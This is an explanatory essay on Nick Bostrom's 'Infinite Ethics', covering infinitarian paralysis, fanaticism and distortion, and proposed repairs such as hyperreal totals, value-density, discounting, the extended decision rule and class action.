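# The distortion problem in Nick Bostrom's "Infinite Ethics"

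## Why an infinite world seems to make every act morally equal

Infinite ethics is the part of moral philosophy concerned with how to judge acts if the universe contains infinitely many people, or infinitely much of anything else that matters. The problem is most serious for aggregative consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong by their effect on the total value of the world, which is the sum of the values of its parts. A familiar example is classical utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. A finite world has a total value even if it is hard to estimate, but an infinite world may have no total, or one that no human act can change. The theory then seems to imply that no act is better or worse than any other.

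Nick Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011) examines at length the ways to repair such theories. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, concluded that every repair he considered has serious side effects. He called one of these side effects distortion, meaning that the device that removes the infinity problem also skews ordinary moral decisions. He released electronic preprints of the paper in 2003, 2005, 2008 and 2009, and presented early versions at a philosophy conference in Canterbury in July 2004 and at a seminar in Oxford in February 2005. The final version appeared in the journal *Analysis and Metaphysics* in 2011.

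### From an infinite world to paralysis

A very large universe is not a problem for an aggregative theory as long as it is finite. Bostrom imagines a hundred thousand other planets whose civilizations had holocausts of their own. The one humans caused would then be a tiny share of all the suffering in the universe, but it would still have added millions of destroyed lives to the total. An aggregative theory sums value, so the absolute difference matters rather than the share.

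Bostrom uses the word "location" for any part of the world that carries value, such as a person, a life, an experience, or a region of space and time. A world is canonically infinite if, for some fixed positive amount ε, infinitely many locations have a value of at least ε and infinitely many have a value of −ε or lower. Roughly, infinitely many people are happy by at least some fixed amount, and infinitely many are unhappy by at least the same amount.

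Without the fixed margin, this definition would include some worlds whose total value is finite. Suppose a world's locations have the values 1, −1, ½, −½, ¼, −¼ and so on forever. These values shrink so fast that they add up to zero in any order, and a good deed would raise that total. There is no finite total when infinitely many positive values and infinitely many negative ones are at least some fixed distance from zero.

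The argument then runs as follows. Infinitely many locations worth at least ε each make an infinite amount of good, and by the same reasoning the world contains an infinite amount of bad. A human being can do only a finite amount of either. In cardinal arithmetic, the standard arithmetic for the sizes of infinite collections, adding or taking away a finite quantity leaves an infinite one as it was: if ℵ₀ stands for the number of whole numbers, then ℵ₀ + 1,000,000 = ℵ₀. So whatever the person does, the world afterwards holds exactly as much good and exactly as much bad as it would have held otherwise. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis. Its starkest consequence is that causing another holocaust and preventing one come out morally equal, and he takes that to refute any theory that implies it. (He does note one philosopher, Quentin Smith, who seems to accept the conclusion.)

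Subtracting the bad from the good doesn't help, because the balance is undefined. Suppose there are infinitely many good locations, each worth k, and infinitely many bad ones, each worth −k. If we group them as (k + k − k) + (k + k − k) + …, each bracket equals k and the sum grows to plus infinity. If we group the same values as (k − k − k) + (k − k − k) + …, each bracket equals −k and the sum falls to minus infinity. Both groupings include every location, because neither kind runs out, and plain addition gives no reason to prefer one.

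It is slightly imprecise to call the acts "equal". The total good and the total bad in the world are each the same whichever act is chosen, but the net value is undefined. This makes little practical difference, since either way the theory cannot rank one act above another.

The problem also affects large differences in value. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, compare two worlds with the same infinite set of locations, each worth 1 in one world and 2 in the other. Nearly everyone would call the second world better, but both totals are infinite, so simple summation ranks the worlds equally. Tarsney and Wilkinson call the simple summation view "naive" and think there are reasonable prospects for a better one. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, attributes the problem to the number system, because standard theories of summation have only one positive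 infinity and so make all infinitely valuable things equal. Ord proposes adding with hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include many infinities of different sizes. Bostrom had also tried this approach.

### Why doubt about the universe does not help

So far the argument has assumed that the world is canonically infinite. Someone might reply that this is speculation, and that until astronomers settle the matter everyone should carry on as before. For a theory that works with expected value, the reply fails. Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. Let p be the probability that the world is canonically infinite, and let g be the amount of good the world would contain if it is finite and a person performs a certain act. The expected amount of good is then

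p × ∞ + (1 − p) × g = ∞

for any p above zero. With p at one in a billion the first term is still infinite, and g, the only part of the formula that depends on what the person does, drops out. The same goes for the expected amount of bad. The expected balance fares worse, because one undefined term with a non-zero probability leaves the whole sum undefined. To escape, a person would have to be completely certain that the world is not canonically infinite.

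Nobody can be that certain. Bostrom thought the evidence favoured an infinite universe. If space is flat or open (curved like a saddle) and has the simplest overall shape, it goes on forever and contains infinitely many planets. Since each planet has some chance of producing intelligent life, it also contains infinitely many people. The question is still unsettled. Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, find a mild preference for open space, whereas earlier data from the Planck satellite, taken alone, had pointed to closed space. Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of the Universe*, add that curvature could not settle whether the universe is infinite, because flat and open spaces can also be finite, and that we may never learn its true shape. This weakens Bostrom's claim that the universe is probably infinite, but it doesn't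 affect the paralysis argument, which needs only a p above zero.

### Who has the problem

The paralysis comes from combining the claim that the value of a world is something like the sum of the values of its parts with the claim that an act's rightness depends on whether it increases or decreases that value. Many theories besides classical utilitarianism include both claims, at least in part.

Average utilitarianism has the same problem, because no one can change the average level of well-being in an infinite world, even if that average is finite when the total is not. If someone adds ten units of happiness to a population of n people, the average rises by 10/n, which approaches zero as n grows without limit. Theories that give extra weight to the worst off have a similar problem. Mixed theories tell people to promote overall well-being but also give them special duties, to their families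 for example, or prohibit certain acts. In an infinite world, the part of such a theory that concerns overall well-being no longer favors any act over another. Whether the remaining duties still give sensible guidance depends on how the theory combines its parts.

Bostrom extends the worry to G. E. Moore's view that a whole can have value beyond that of its parts. If the relevant wholes are societies or planets, there may well be infinitely many of them. If the only relevant whole is the universe, it is unclear whether anyone could change its value by altering the vanishingly small part within their reach. The dissertation *Infinite aggregation* (2021) reports arguments that even "minimally aggregative" theories give absurd verdicts if there is any chance, however small, that the universe is infinite, though its aim is to show that such theories can survive.

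Philosophers have dismissed infinite stakes before, in Pascal's wager. The infinite reward of heaven is supposed to make any chance of winning it worth any earthly sacrifice. A person can answer Pascal by saying that they do not want heaven infinitely much. This is a good answer if what someone has reason to do depends on what they prefer. Most people turn the wager down even after thinking about it, which shows that they place no infinite value on heaven. Bostrom concedes that this reply is unavailable under some theories of self-interested rationality, but it is available under many.

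For an aggregationist, the value of a world is the sum of the value it contains, regardless of how strongly anyone wants that world. If infinitely many locations are each worth more than some fixed positive amount, the good in that world is infinite, and an aggregationist cannot deny this without giving up the idea that values add. Bostrom considers in a note whether to limit the total, so that each further unit of happiness adds less value than the one before. This does not help. The value of the world would then be finite, but the infinite happiness and unhappiness already in it would have brought both the good and the bad to their limits, and no human act would change either total.

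### What a repair can change, and how to judge it

To look for a way out, Bostrom takes aggregative consequentialism apart into four rules.

| Rule | What it fixes | Standard setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value rule | Which kinds of thing have value, and how much | Differs between theories: pleasure, satisfied preferences, virtue and so on |
| Domain rule | Which of those values count | All of them, everywhere in the cosmos |
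| Aggregation rule | How the values combine into a total | The cardinal sum |
| Selection rule | Which acts are right, given the result | Those with the highest expected value |

Changing the value rule from pleasure to virtue or flourishing democracies doesn't help, because a canonically infinite world will contain infinitely many instances of those too. That leaves the other three rules. A new aggregation rule would add values differently, for example by using hyperreal numbers. A new domain rule might discount what is far away, or count only what the agent causes. A new selection rule would keep the sum but change how people choose in light of it. One proposal, the extended decision rule, puts the chances of infinite good and bad ahead of everything else, while another, infinity shades, ignores every possibility in which the world contains infinite value.

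Bostrom sets four tests for a repair. The most basic is that it must end the paralysis in which all acts come out equal. It must also avoid fanaticism, which for him means letting any chance of infinite value, however small, outweigh any finite value, however large. It should keep the spirit of aggregative consequentialism, because a repair that throws out too many of the intuitions behind the theory amounts to abandoning it. The last test is that it should avoid distortion.

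Bostrom introduces this last test in a single sentence, which says only that some remedies bring "subtle distortions into moral deliberation" and that an illustration will follow. The main illustration is a case called Research Council, which he uses against infinity shades. Distortion is easy to overlook, perhaps because its introduction is so brief. The summary on LessWrong's *infinities in ethics* page, for instance, mentions paralysis and fanaticism but not distortion, and a reader who starts there could easily think "fanaticism" covers every problem with the remedies.

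Fanaticism and distortion are separate faults, and Bostrom lists them separately from the abstract onwards. A fanatical theory gives infinite value so much weight that a far-fetched possibility overrides every ordinary concern. Distortion can arise even when infinite value has no weight. Infinity shades ignore infinite value, and Bostrom objects that this can also lead to bad decisions, even in mundane situations. In his closing list of drawbacks, he attributes serious distortions to infinity shades used alone and a severe fanaticism problem to the extended decision rule used alone, so avoiding one fault can introduce the other.

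How serious these problems are depends on how much one asks of a moral theory, which Bostrom leaves open. On the strictest standard, a theory fails if it gives a shocking verdict in even one possible case, however improbable or even physically impossible that case is. A more lenient standard requires sensible advice in cases that are at least somewhat realistic, including any that people have a non-trivial chance of facing, but may forgive odd verdicts elsewhere if the theory is simple or complete enough. The laxest standard requires only that the theory normally avoid perverse advice in the cases people are most likely to face. The choice of standard matters for the repairs, because several of them work only on the factual assumption that the problematic cases will seldom come up. The unrepaired theory fails even the laxest standard, because every decision involves some chance that the world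 is canonically infinite.

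## Adding up infinite value in a different way

The paralysis arises because total value is the same, or undefined, whatever anyone does. Some proposals try to avoid this by dropping the total and only comparing worlds with one another. Others replace the ordinary sum with an average or calculate it using a richer kind of number.

### Ranking worlds without a total

A world with 2 units of value at every location seems better than one with 1, even though both totals are infinite. The philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan built a family of principles on this intuition, and Bostrom starts from those principles. Under the weakest, the Basic Idea, one world is better than another with the same locations if it has more value in every finite set of those locations.

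The Basic Idea gives no verdict once a single location goes the other way:

2, 2, 2, 2, 2, …
1, 3, 1, 1, 1, …

Vallentyne and Kagan's first strengthening, SBI1, applies when we can expand any finite set of locations by finitely many more so that the first world is ahead, and stays ahead whatever we add after that. The first world is then better. For the worlds 2, 2, 2, … and 1, 3, 1, 1, …, the worst starting point is the second location alone, where the first world trails by 1. Adding any two other locations puts it ahead by 1, and each one after that adds another 1 to its lead. So SBI1 ranks the first world above the second.

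SBI1 fails when each world is better at infinitely many locations. Suppose an immortal person's daily well-being is either 3, 2, 3, 2, … or 4, 0, 4, 0, …. The second life is better by 1 on odd days, and the first is better by 2 on even days. We can cancel the first life's lead over any finite set of days by adding enough odd days. SBI2 prevents this by comparing the worlds only over bounded regions, which here means unbroken stretches of days. Every stretch of four days or more contains more well-being in the first life, so SBI2 ranks it higher. This works even if the immortal has always existed and there is no first day to count from.

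SBI2 needs locations with what Vallentyne and Kagan call an "essential natural order". Days plausibly have one, but people do not. Bostrom shows why this matters with Hotel Hilbert, which has infinitely many rooms and one guest in each. A guest's well-being is either 1 or 0, and the rooms, in order, could look like this:

1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …
1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …

If the rooms are the locations, SBI2 ranks the first arrangement higher, because two rooms in three have a happy guest instead of one in three. But both arrangements contain infinitely many happy guests and infinitely many others, so the guests could turn the second into the first just by swapping rooms. By SBI2, the world would then be better, although each guest would be exactly as happy as before. Classical utilitarians can't easily accept this, because they give no basic moral importance to where a person lives. Bostrom thinks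 some other aggregative theories could treat it as a fairly minor concession.

Bostrom also considers falling back on SBI1, which doesn't use a natural order, and says it could not then handle the hotel example, but this is a slip. No room has a lower value in the first arrangement and every third room has a higher one, so the first arrangement stays ahead once the set includes room 2. Even SBI1 therefore implies that moving the guests improves the world, so the problem does not come only from the appeal to order.

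Perhaps, then, the locations should be people and not rooms. Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite Utility*, adapts a case from James Cain to show that this choice matters. One person is born in each period and lives for two periods, the first bad and the second good. The first person gets −2 and then 4, the next −8 and then 16, the next −32 and then 64, and so on. Every life is good overall, but in every period the newcomer's suffering outweighs the older person's happiness (in the second period, 4 − 8 = −4). This world is therefore better than one where everyone always has zero if we compare them person by person, but worse if we compare them period by period.

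Most people give priority to persons here, but then the principles rarely apply. SBI1 requires the same locations in both futures, and large choices made today affect who will be born later, so two possible futures soon have nobody in common. Jonsson proposes to treat "the person born at time t" as the location, whoever that turns out to be. Such locations exist in both futures and come in an order. However, in some contrived cases where the same people live in both worlds but at different times, the rule ranks the world that is worse for some of them and better for none above the other.

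Even if someone added a clause for each remaining pair of worlds, the resulting ranking would still not measure how much better one world is than another. People need that measure when they are uncertain what their acts will lead to. In Bostrom's example, act A is certain to produce 1, 2, 7, 4, 5, 10, …. Act B produces 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, … with probability p, and otherwise 1, 1, 1, …. SBI2 ranks B's good outcome first, A's outcome second and B's bad outcome last. Whether B is worth the risk depends on how far apart these outcomes are, which the ranking doesn't measure.

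Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived sizes from rankings, but they started from an individual's preferences among gambles. An ethical theory would need a moral ranking of gambles to do the same, and it lacks one.

### Value-density

A world with infinite total value can still have a finite average value, called its value-density. To find it, we pick a point in spacetime, draw a sphere around it, subtract the bad inside the sphere from the good, and divide by the sphere's size. If the result approaches the same number k as the sphere grows, wherever the centre is, k is the value-density. The immortal life 3, 2, 3, 2, … has a density of 2.5 per day, while 4, 0, 4, 0, … has a density of 2. These are ordinary numbers, so we can multiply them by probabilities.

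The density k exists only if the world is roughly uniform on a large scale. If the values at successive locations are 4, 5, 6, 7, …, the average grows without limit, so there is no k. Density also depends on where things are, so moving the guests in Hotel Hilbert can double it. Nor does it measure total value. Bostrom points out that an aggregationist must prefer a large happy world to a small one with the same density, and must therefore rank every infinite world with positive density above every finite world, which leads to a form of fanaticism.

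For someone deciding what to do, the worst flaw of value-density is that, as with average utilitarianism, no single person can change the average of an infinite world. A rescue leaves the density unchanged, so the paralysis returns. Bostrom keeps value-density only in combination with class action, which judges an act as part of what infinitely many similar agents do.

Ord compares the ordinary sum to a camera sensor washed out by a bright scene, and the average to a dark filter over the lens. Averaging distinguishes 2, 2, 2, … from 1, 1, 1, …, but it hides the smaller difference between 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, ….

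### Hyperreal totals

Hyperreal numbers can represent both differences. One can construct them from infinite sequences of real numbers. The ordinary number 5 becomes (5, 5, 5, …), while (1, 2, 3, …) is an infinite number, written ω. Addition and multiplication work place by place, so ω + 1 is (2, 3, 4, …), which is larger than ω. The inverse of ω is (1, 1/2, 1/3, …), which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Two sequences that differ in only finitely many places represent the same number.

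Because of that last rule, we can't use a world's list of values as its hyperreal total. The lists 1, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 3, 1, 1, … differ in only one place, so they would represent the same number, and the two extra units would not count. Bostrom therefore uses running totals, an idea he credits to Ord, so that an extra unit raises every entry from that point on.

| World | Running totals | Value |
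| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
| 1, 3, 1, 1, … | 1, 4, 5, 6, … | ω + 2 |
| 1, 4, 1, 1, … | 1, 5, 6, 7, … | ω + 3 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2ω |

Now choices under risk have answers. Suppose one act is certain to produce ω + 2, and another produces ω with probability p and ω + 3 otherwise. The expected value of the gamble is

p × ω + (1 − p) × (ω + 3) = ω + 3 − 3p.

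This is more than ω + 2 exactly when p is below 1/3. The infinite parts cancel, and an ordinary comparison is left.

The same arithmetic settles the choice between acts A and B that SBI2 left open. The running totals of A's outcome and of B's good outcome both grow like ω²/2, while B's bad outcome is worth only ω. If B succeeds with any real probability p below 1, its expected value grows like p × ω²/2, so A is better however close p is to 1. This conflicts with the continuity axiom of standard decision theory, which requires some gamble between the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. A reader objected to Ord that this axiom is part of the usual justification for maximizing expected value. Ord replied that the axiom is obviously false when some outcomes are infinitely better than others. He assumes that expected value has other justifications, but he hasn't worked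 one out.

Another difficulty arises when each of two sequences has the larger entry in infinitely many places, as with (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …). To decide which is larger, mathematicians use an ultrafilter, a rule that labels some sets of places "large". Any set missing only finitely many places is large. For every set of places, either it or its complement is large, but not both. Any set that contains a large set is large, and so is the overlap of two large sets. One hyperreal is greater than another if its sequence has the larger entry on a large set of places. There are many ultrafilters, and in cases like this one, the choice of ultrafilter determines which sequence is larger.

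Bostrom's example compares a world of zeros with the world 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, …. The second world's running totals repeat the cycle 1, −1, 0, so they equal 1 at places 1, 4, 7, …, −1 at places 2, 5, 8, …, and 0 at places 3, 6, 9, …. Every ultrafilter makes exactly one of these three sets of places large. The second world is better than the world of zeros if the first set is large, worse if the second is, and equally good if the third is. Nothing in either world favours one ultrafilter over another. The choice is harmless in pure mathematics, but Bostrom thinks it undesirable for a theory of value to rest on something so arbitrary. A defender of the approach can reply that people's intuitions about this pair are just as unsettled.

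### Ord's theory of infinite sums

Ord develops the method into a general theory of infinite sums and integrals. Marcus Pivato had explored the same idea for streams of utility in a 2008 working paper. To add up an infinite series, Ord sums it up to the ω-th term. If standard mathematics gives a finite answer, his is the same or differs by an infinitesimal. If the standard answer is plus infinity, his can be more specific. For example, 1 + 2 + 3 + … comes to ω(ω + 1)/2. The method also gives specific sizes to the infinite expected values of gambles.

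Ord sees three ways to deal with the choice of ultrafilter. One could call a sum undefined whenever its value depends on that choice. One could pick a particular ultrafilter, although nobody can fully specify one. Ord prefers to count a claim as determinately true if it holds on every ultrafilter, determinately false if it holds on none, and indeterminate otherwise. For example, the running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2, …. The sum is (ω + 1)/2 if the set of odd places is large, and −ω/2 if the set of even places is large. So the sum is determinately infinite, but it is indeterminate whether it is positive.

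Ord then adds 7 to one term of this series, which raises the sum by exactly 7 on every ultrafilter. This largely answers Bostrom's worry, because we can know that a rescue would improve a world even when we can't say whether the whole world is good or bad. Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026) lists the underdetermined ultrafilter among the problems that Ord's proposal creates. This is a fair objection for comparisons between very different worlds, but the choice of ultrafilter matters much less for acts with finite effects.

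Without a chosen ultrafilter, Ord's theory ranks streams of utility exactly as economists' older overtaking criterion does. Under that criterion, one stream is better than another if its running total stays higher from some time onward. Ord accepts this and says that anyone who wants only a ranking should use the simpler rule. His method also gives the size of each stream's value, which makes it possible to calculate differences, ratios and expected values.

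Those sizes depend on how the sum is set up, even when the gamble is the same. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of winning 2ⁿ units, for every positive whole number n. Each n contributes 1 to the expected value, so adding these contributions in order gives ω. Ord instead goes through prizes of 1, 2, 3, 4, … units in order. Most of these have no chance of occurring and contribute zero, so the sum is about log₂ ω, a far smaller infinity.

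Adding up value across space is harder than across time because a sum over time can start at the present, but a sum over space has to expand outward from somewhere, and physicists know of no privileged centre. Bostrom centres the expansion on the person deciding, but two people standing two steps apart can then disagree by an infinite amount about the value of the same world. In his example, the locations along a line are worth …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. Starting at −1, the running totals are −1, −3, −5, …, which is −2ω + 1. Starting at +1, they are 1, 3, 5, …, which is 2ω − 1.

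Ord says that his theory needs such an origin and would need substantial further work before it could apply to a realistic universe. He also doesn't see how to apply it to people in no particular order, which is how many utilitarians think of the problem. The theory also doesn't yet combine several infinite dimensions consistently. For example, a world with ω units at every moment would seem to be worth ω², but the stream 1, 3, 5, … has the same value even though it is worse at every moment.

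### Why rearrangement has to matter

SBI1, SBI2, value-density and hyperreal totals can all change their verdict when infinitely many values change places. For a theory that respects improvements, some of this is unavoidable. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, discuss a soccer team with infinitely many positions, where the players' talent levels are

…, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, ….

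A trainer improves the player at every position by one unit, giving

…, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, ….

The team has improved according to the weak Pareto principle, under which a world is better if it has more value at every location. But the second list is just the first one shifted by a place, so anyone who ignores all rearrangements must call the teams equally good. Nobody can therefore consistently accept both the weak Pareto principle and the principle that rearrangements never matter.

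If improving a single location is enough to make a world better, the conflict arises even more easily. In *Infinity in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001), Vallentyne compares the sequences 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The first is higher at the second location and equal everywhere else. But it is also an infinite reordering of the other sequence, since both contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros.

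Joel Hamkins and Barbara Montero concluded that weak Pareto should be rejected because only the pattern of value matters. Lauwers and Vallentyne defend it by starting with a team whose players are all at 0. Raising one player to 1 makes the team better, since its finite sum rises from 0 to 1. Raising all the others to 1 surely doesn't make it worse, so a team of ones is better than a team of zeros. They then add a principle they call Zero Independence, under which the ranking of two worlds depends only on the differences between them at each location. The trained soccer team differs from the untrained one by 1 at every position, just as the ones differ from the zeros, so it must be better too. Zero Independence is the questionable step, because although it is natural for someone who thinks value adds, a person who cares only about the overall pattern has little reason to accept it.

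Ord also keeps Pareto. His totals stay the same when finitely many values trade places but can change when infinitely many do, which is a weaker kind of impartiality than utilitarians are used to. Permutation invariance is a different condition. It requires the ranking of two worlds to stay the same when both are reordered in the same way, even if infinitely many values move. Ord's totals violate it. They rank 3, 2, 3, 2, … above 4, 0, 4, 0, …, but if we reorder both lives so that three odd days come before each even day, the second life ranks higher, because it adds 12 every four days and the first adds 11. SBI1 satisfies permutation invariance, and *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) studies rankings that do.

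Even to satisfy just Pareto and finite rearrangement, a ranking must either leave some pairs of worlds unranked or rely on the axiom of choice, a mathematical principle that guarantees certain objects exist without giving any way to construct them. William Zame, whose work Ord cites for this result, also claimed that such rankings must fail to decide between nearly all pairs. *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (Greinecker and Nielsen 2025) disproves that claim by showing that some of these rankings strictly order almost every pair. But the proof also uses the axiom of choice, so nobody could use such a ranking to make a decision.

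The clash between Pareto and full rearrangement has an exception. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) consider improvements that raise all but finitely many people and lower nobody. A numerical measure of welfare can rise with every such improvement and stay the same under every rearrangement if and only if the possible levels of well-being contain no copy of the integers, meaning no chain that runs upward and downward without end. Levels of 1, 2, 3, … meet this condition. Any continuous scale violates it, even one between 0 and 1, because it contains chains such as …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …. An aggregationist would gain little from this exception, because even where the measure exists, it is little like addition. For the levels 1, 2, 3, …, Dubey and Laguzzi first count the people at the lowest level, and fewer is always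 better. A world with one person at level 1 and everyone else at level 100 is therefore worse than a world with everyone at level 2.

### Discounting for distance

Discounting is an older way to keep infinite sums finite. It gives each location less weight the further it is from the person deciding. Bostrom classes this as a change to the domain rule, because it alters how much each location counts before the values are added.

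Bostrom objects that discounting would have to cover space as well as time, since an infinite universe could contain infinitely many people alive today. Many philosophers are already suspicious of caring less about suffering because it happens later, and caring less because it happens further away seems absurd. He quotes Derek Parfit on the idea of a discount rate of "n percent per yard".

Discounting doesn't even guarantee a finite total. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on, and the locations are worth 2, 4, 8, and so on. Each location then contributes 1, so the sum is infinite. For any fixed discount rate, there are worlds where value grows fast enough to make the total infinite. To exclude them all, the weight would have to fall to zero at some finite distance, beyond which nothing would matter morally. Bostrom calls this a travesty of aggregative consequentialism and drops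 the approach.

Economists often justify discounting future well-being by the need to avoid infinite sums, and decision theorists make a similar case for bounded utility, which puts a ceiling on how good any outcome can be. Ord objects that both devices also change verdicts in finite cases. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a harm a century from now counts for about a nineteenth as much as the same harm today. If utility is bounded, the value of an extra happy life must depend on how many other people exist. This fits Bostrom's idea of distortion, though he does not apply the word to discounting. Ord thinks such changes "should have been an absolute last-resort" and that hyperreal sums make them unnecessary.

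Ord has a good case for applying his method to time, since it gives sensible values to endless futures and counts a harm equally whenever it occurs. His case is weaker for space, where his sums still need a centre. The method also doesn't solve the problem of fanaticism, as Ord acknowledges, because any real chance of gaining ω outweighs every finite good.

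## Giving infinite value priority, and the problem of fanaticism

Another kind of repair keeps the way value is added up and changes the selection rule, which uses the result to pick the right acts. Even someone who thinks the universe is probably infinite should accept some chance that it is finite. Bostrom suggests that if nothing people do matters in the infinite case, perhaps they should base their choices on the finite case.

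### The extended decision rule

Bostrom compares feeding the starving with committing genocide, and supposes for simplicity that the world is either finite or canonically infinite. In the infinite world, neither act changes the total, so neither is better. In the finite world, feeding the starving is better. Decision theorists call this dominance, because feeding the starving is better in one case and worse in none. This seems to be a reason to choose it, however small the chance that the world is finite. The argument doesn't require multiplying a probability by infinity, so it avoids the infinite term that swamped the expected-value calculation.

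However, some acts might change the chance that the world contains infinite good or infinite bad. The extended decision rule (EDR) deals with these first:

1. For each available act, take the probability that the world contains infinite good and at most a finite amount of bad, given that act. Subtract the probability that it contains infinite bad and at most a finite amount of good. Keep only the acts for which the difference is largest.
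2. If more than one act is left, choose the one with the highest expected value on the assumption that the world is finite.

Suppose act A has a 5 in a billion chance of infinite good and a 3 in a billion chance of infinite bad, while act B's chances are 4 and 1 in a billion. Subtracting the chance of infinite bad from the chance of infinite good gives 2 in a billion for A and 3 in a billion for B, so B is right and A is wrong, whatever finite good or harm they do. The first step generalizes George Schlesinger's principle for Pascal's wager, that one should choose the act most likely to secure the infinite reward.

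Canonically infinite worlds count toward neither probability, because they contain infinite amounts of both good and bad. So a person nearly certain of living in such a world can still reach the second step, where feeding the starving ranks above genocide. That step considers only finite worlds, so it can distort ordinary decisions as infinity shades do, but Bostrom objects mainly to the first step.

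### A million species for almost nothing

Suppose an act would raise the probability of infinite good by 0.00000000000001% without affecting the probability of infinite bad, but would also certainly wipe out a million human species across the galaxy. The EDR implies that this act is right and refusing to do it is wrong, even though it will almost certainly do no good. Bostrom calls this the fanaticism problem.

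Bostrom worries more about how the rule would affect the decisions people actually face. Someone with a lenient standard for moral theories might forgive the rule if it went wrong only in philosophers' examples. But one can tell endless coherent stories in which, for example, a deity will use infinite powers for good or ill depending on what we do. None of these stories seems to deserve a probability of exactly zero, and under the EDR the slightest chance that one is true outweighs every finite consideration. People who followed the rule might become obsessed with such stories.

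Aggregative theories have a milder version of this problem even without infinities. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe outweighs any other consideration if the catastrophe would affect enough people. But when the stakes are finite, one can often reply that the chance of success is too small to justify the sacrifice. That reply works for infinite stakes only if the chance is smaller than every positive real number, and Bostrom doubts that anyone could be so sure that they can't make a difference.

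### Attempts to keep the advice sane

A defender of the EDR might say that the far-fetched possibilities cancel out. For every deity who rewards genocide with infinite good, we can imagine an equally likely one who punishes it with infinite bad. The first step then ends in a tie, and the choice depends on finite considerations.

Bostrom replies that the cancellation would have to be exact, "down to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond". The probabilities people give to such stories depend on how simple the stories seem, loose analogies, what authorities have said and gut feelings. It would be almost miraculous if these influences balanced perfectly. If they don't, the defence makes things worse, because a mere hunch would justify the loss of a million species.

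An exact tie is plausible for some infinite possibilities. Tarsney and Wilkinson discuss cosmological models in which random fluctuations keep producing conscious brains forever, long after ordinary life has ended. What we do today might affect which brains appear, but we have no evidence linking any particular act to any particular brain, so the probabilities are the same whatever we choose. But helping humanity survive this century makes it more likely that our descendants will learn to create new universes, or to perform infinitely many computations in a finite time. A single imbalance like this is enough to decide the choice at the EDR's first step, so exact ties among other possibilities don't solve the rule's problem.

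The other defence is that infinite considerations do favour some acts over others, but that these are roughly the acts ordinary morality recommends. Bostrom calls such a claim an empirical stabilizing assumption and gives two examples. In the theological example, humans are the only intelligent species in a finite universe, and God judges them collectively. If humanity shows enough moral merit, everyone gets an infinitely long life in heaven. Otherwise, the world soon ends. In the naturalistic example, our descendants discover physics that lets them create infinitely many people. Presumably, ending world hunger makes them more likely to survive to do this and use the power well, and genocide makes them less likely to. The absolute chance can be minute, since the EDR only compares acts with one another.

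The naturalistic assumption is the more believable of the two, and it gives the EDR a reason to condemn genocide. It helps less with everyday choices. Suppose a government can fund either famine relief or a project that lowers the risk of human extinction very slightly more than famine relief would. If survival is the main route to infinite good, the EDR favours the project however many people starve. A stabilizing assumption must therefore cover many comparisons, and Bostrom concedes that the threat of fanaticism remains unless someone is willing to commit to such an assumption.

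Following the EDR might mostly mean studying infinite possibilities, since even a little knowledge about them would be enormously valuable. People would not necessarily have to drop everything for cosmology and theology, because building a fairer, richer and better-educated society may be the best way to reach an informed view in the long run. Bostrom therefore thinks the practical consequences "may not be all that radical".

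Bostrom still finds the EDR's reasons disturbing. If evidence that the world is canonically infinite kept growing, and the link between our acts and infinite value kept weakening, the EDR would make genocide wrong only because some tiny chance remained that the world is finite or that our acts are correlated with infinite value. He asks whether its wrongness could "really dangle on such a dainty thread". A defender can say that genocide is wrong for the familiar reasons, such as the suffering and war it causes, and that only the ultimate explanation is obscure, as a Kantian explanation would be to the many people who have never heard of Kantian ethics. This answers the complaint that the explanation is esoteric, but it doesn't explain why the familiar reasons should lose their force if the last doubt about an infinite universe disappeared.

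### Class action

Class action makes infinite stakes less unusual, because infinitely many people acting alike can change infinitely many parts of an infinite world, while one person can change only a finite part. In one version, an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. Another version relies on the idea that an infinite universe plausibly contains infinitely many exact copies of each of us. Bostrom writes "YOU" for all of a person's copies taken together.

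Class action doesn't end the paralysis on its own, because the ordinary sum of value stays undefined even when infinitely many people act. It can work together with value-density, the average value per unit of space. Suppose that each region of volume V contains one copy of a certain person, that each copy sees a child drowning, and that each rescue adds 50 units of value. A single rescue still leaves the density unchanged. But if every copy rescues a child, the average over N regions rises by

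(N × 50) / (N × V) = 50 / V,

however large N is.

Nobody controls their distant copies, but what one copy decides is evidence of what the others decide. If deciding to save the child raises the expected share of copies who do so from 60 to 90 percent, the expected density rises by 15/V. Under evidential decision theory, the value of an act depends partly on what it is evidence for, so this rise is a reason to save the child. Under causal decision theory, only what the act brings about matters, so supporters of that theory would reject the reasoning, though Bostrom says they could still adopt class action as a purely moral principle. Tarsney and Wilkinson add that if we treat doubt about decision theory like doubt about facts, just giving evidential decision theory some credence might bring infinite effects into the calculation.

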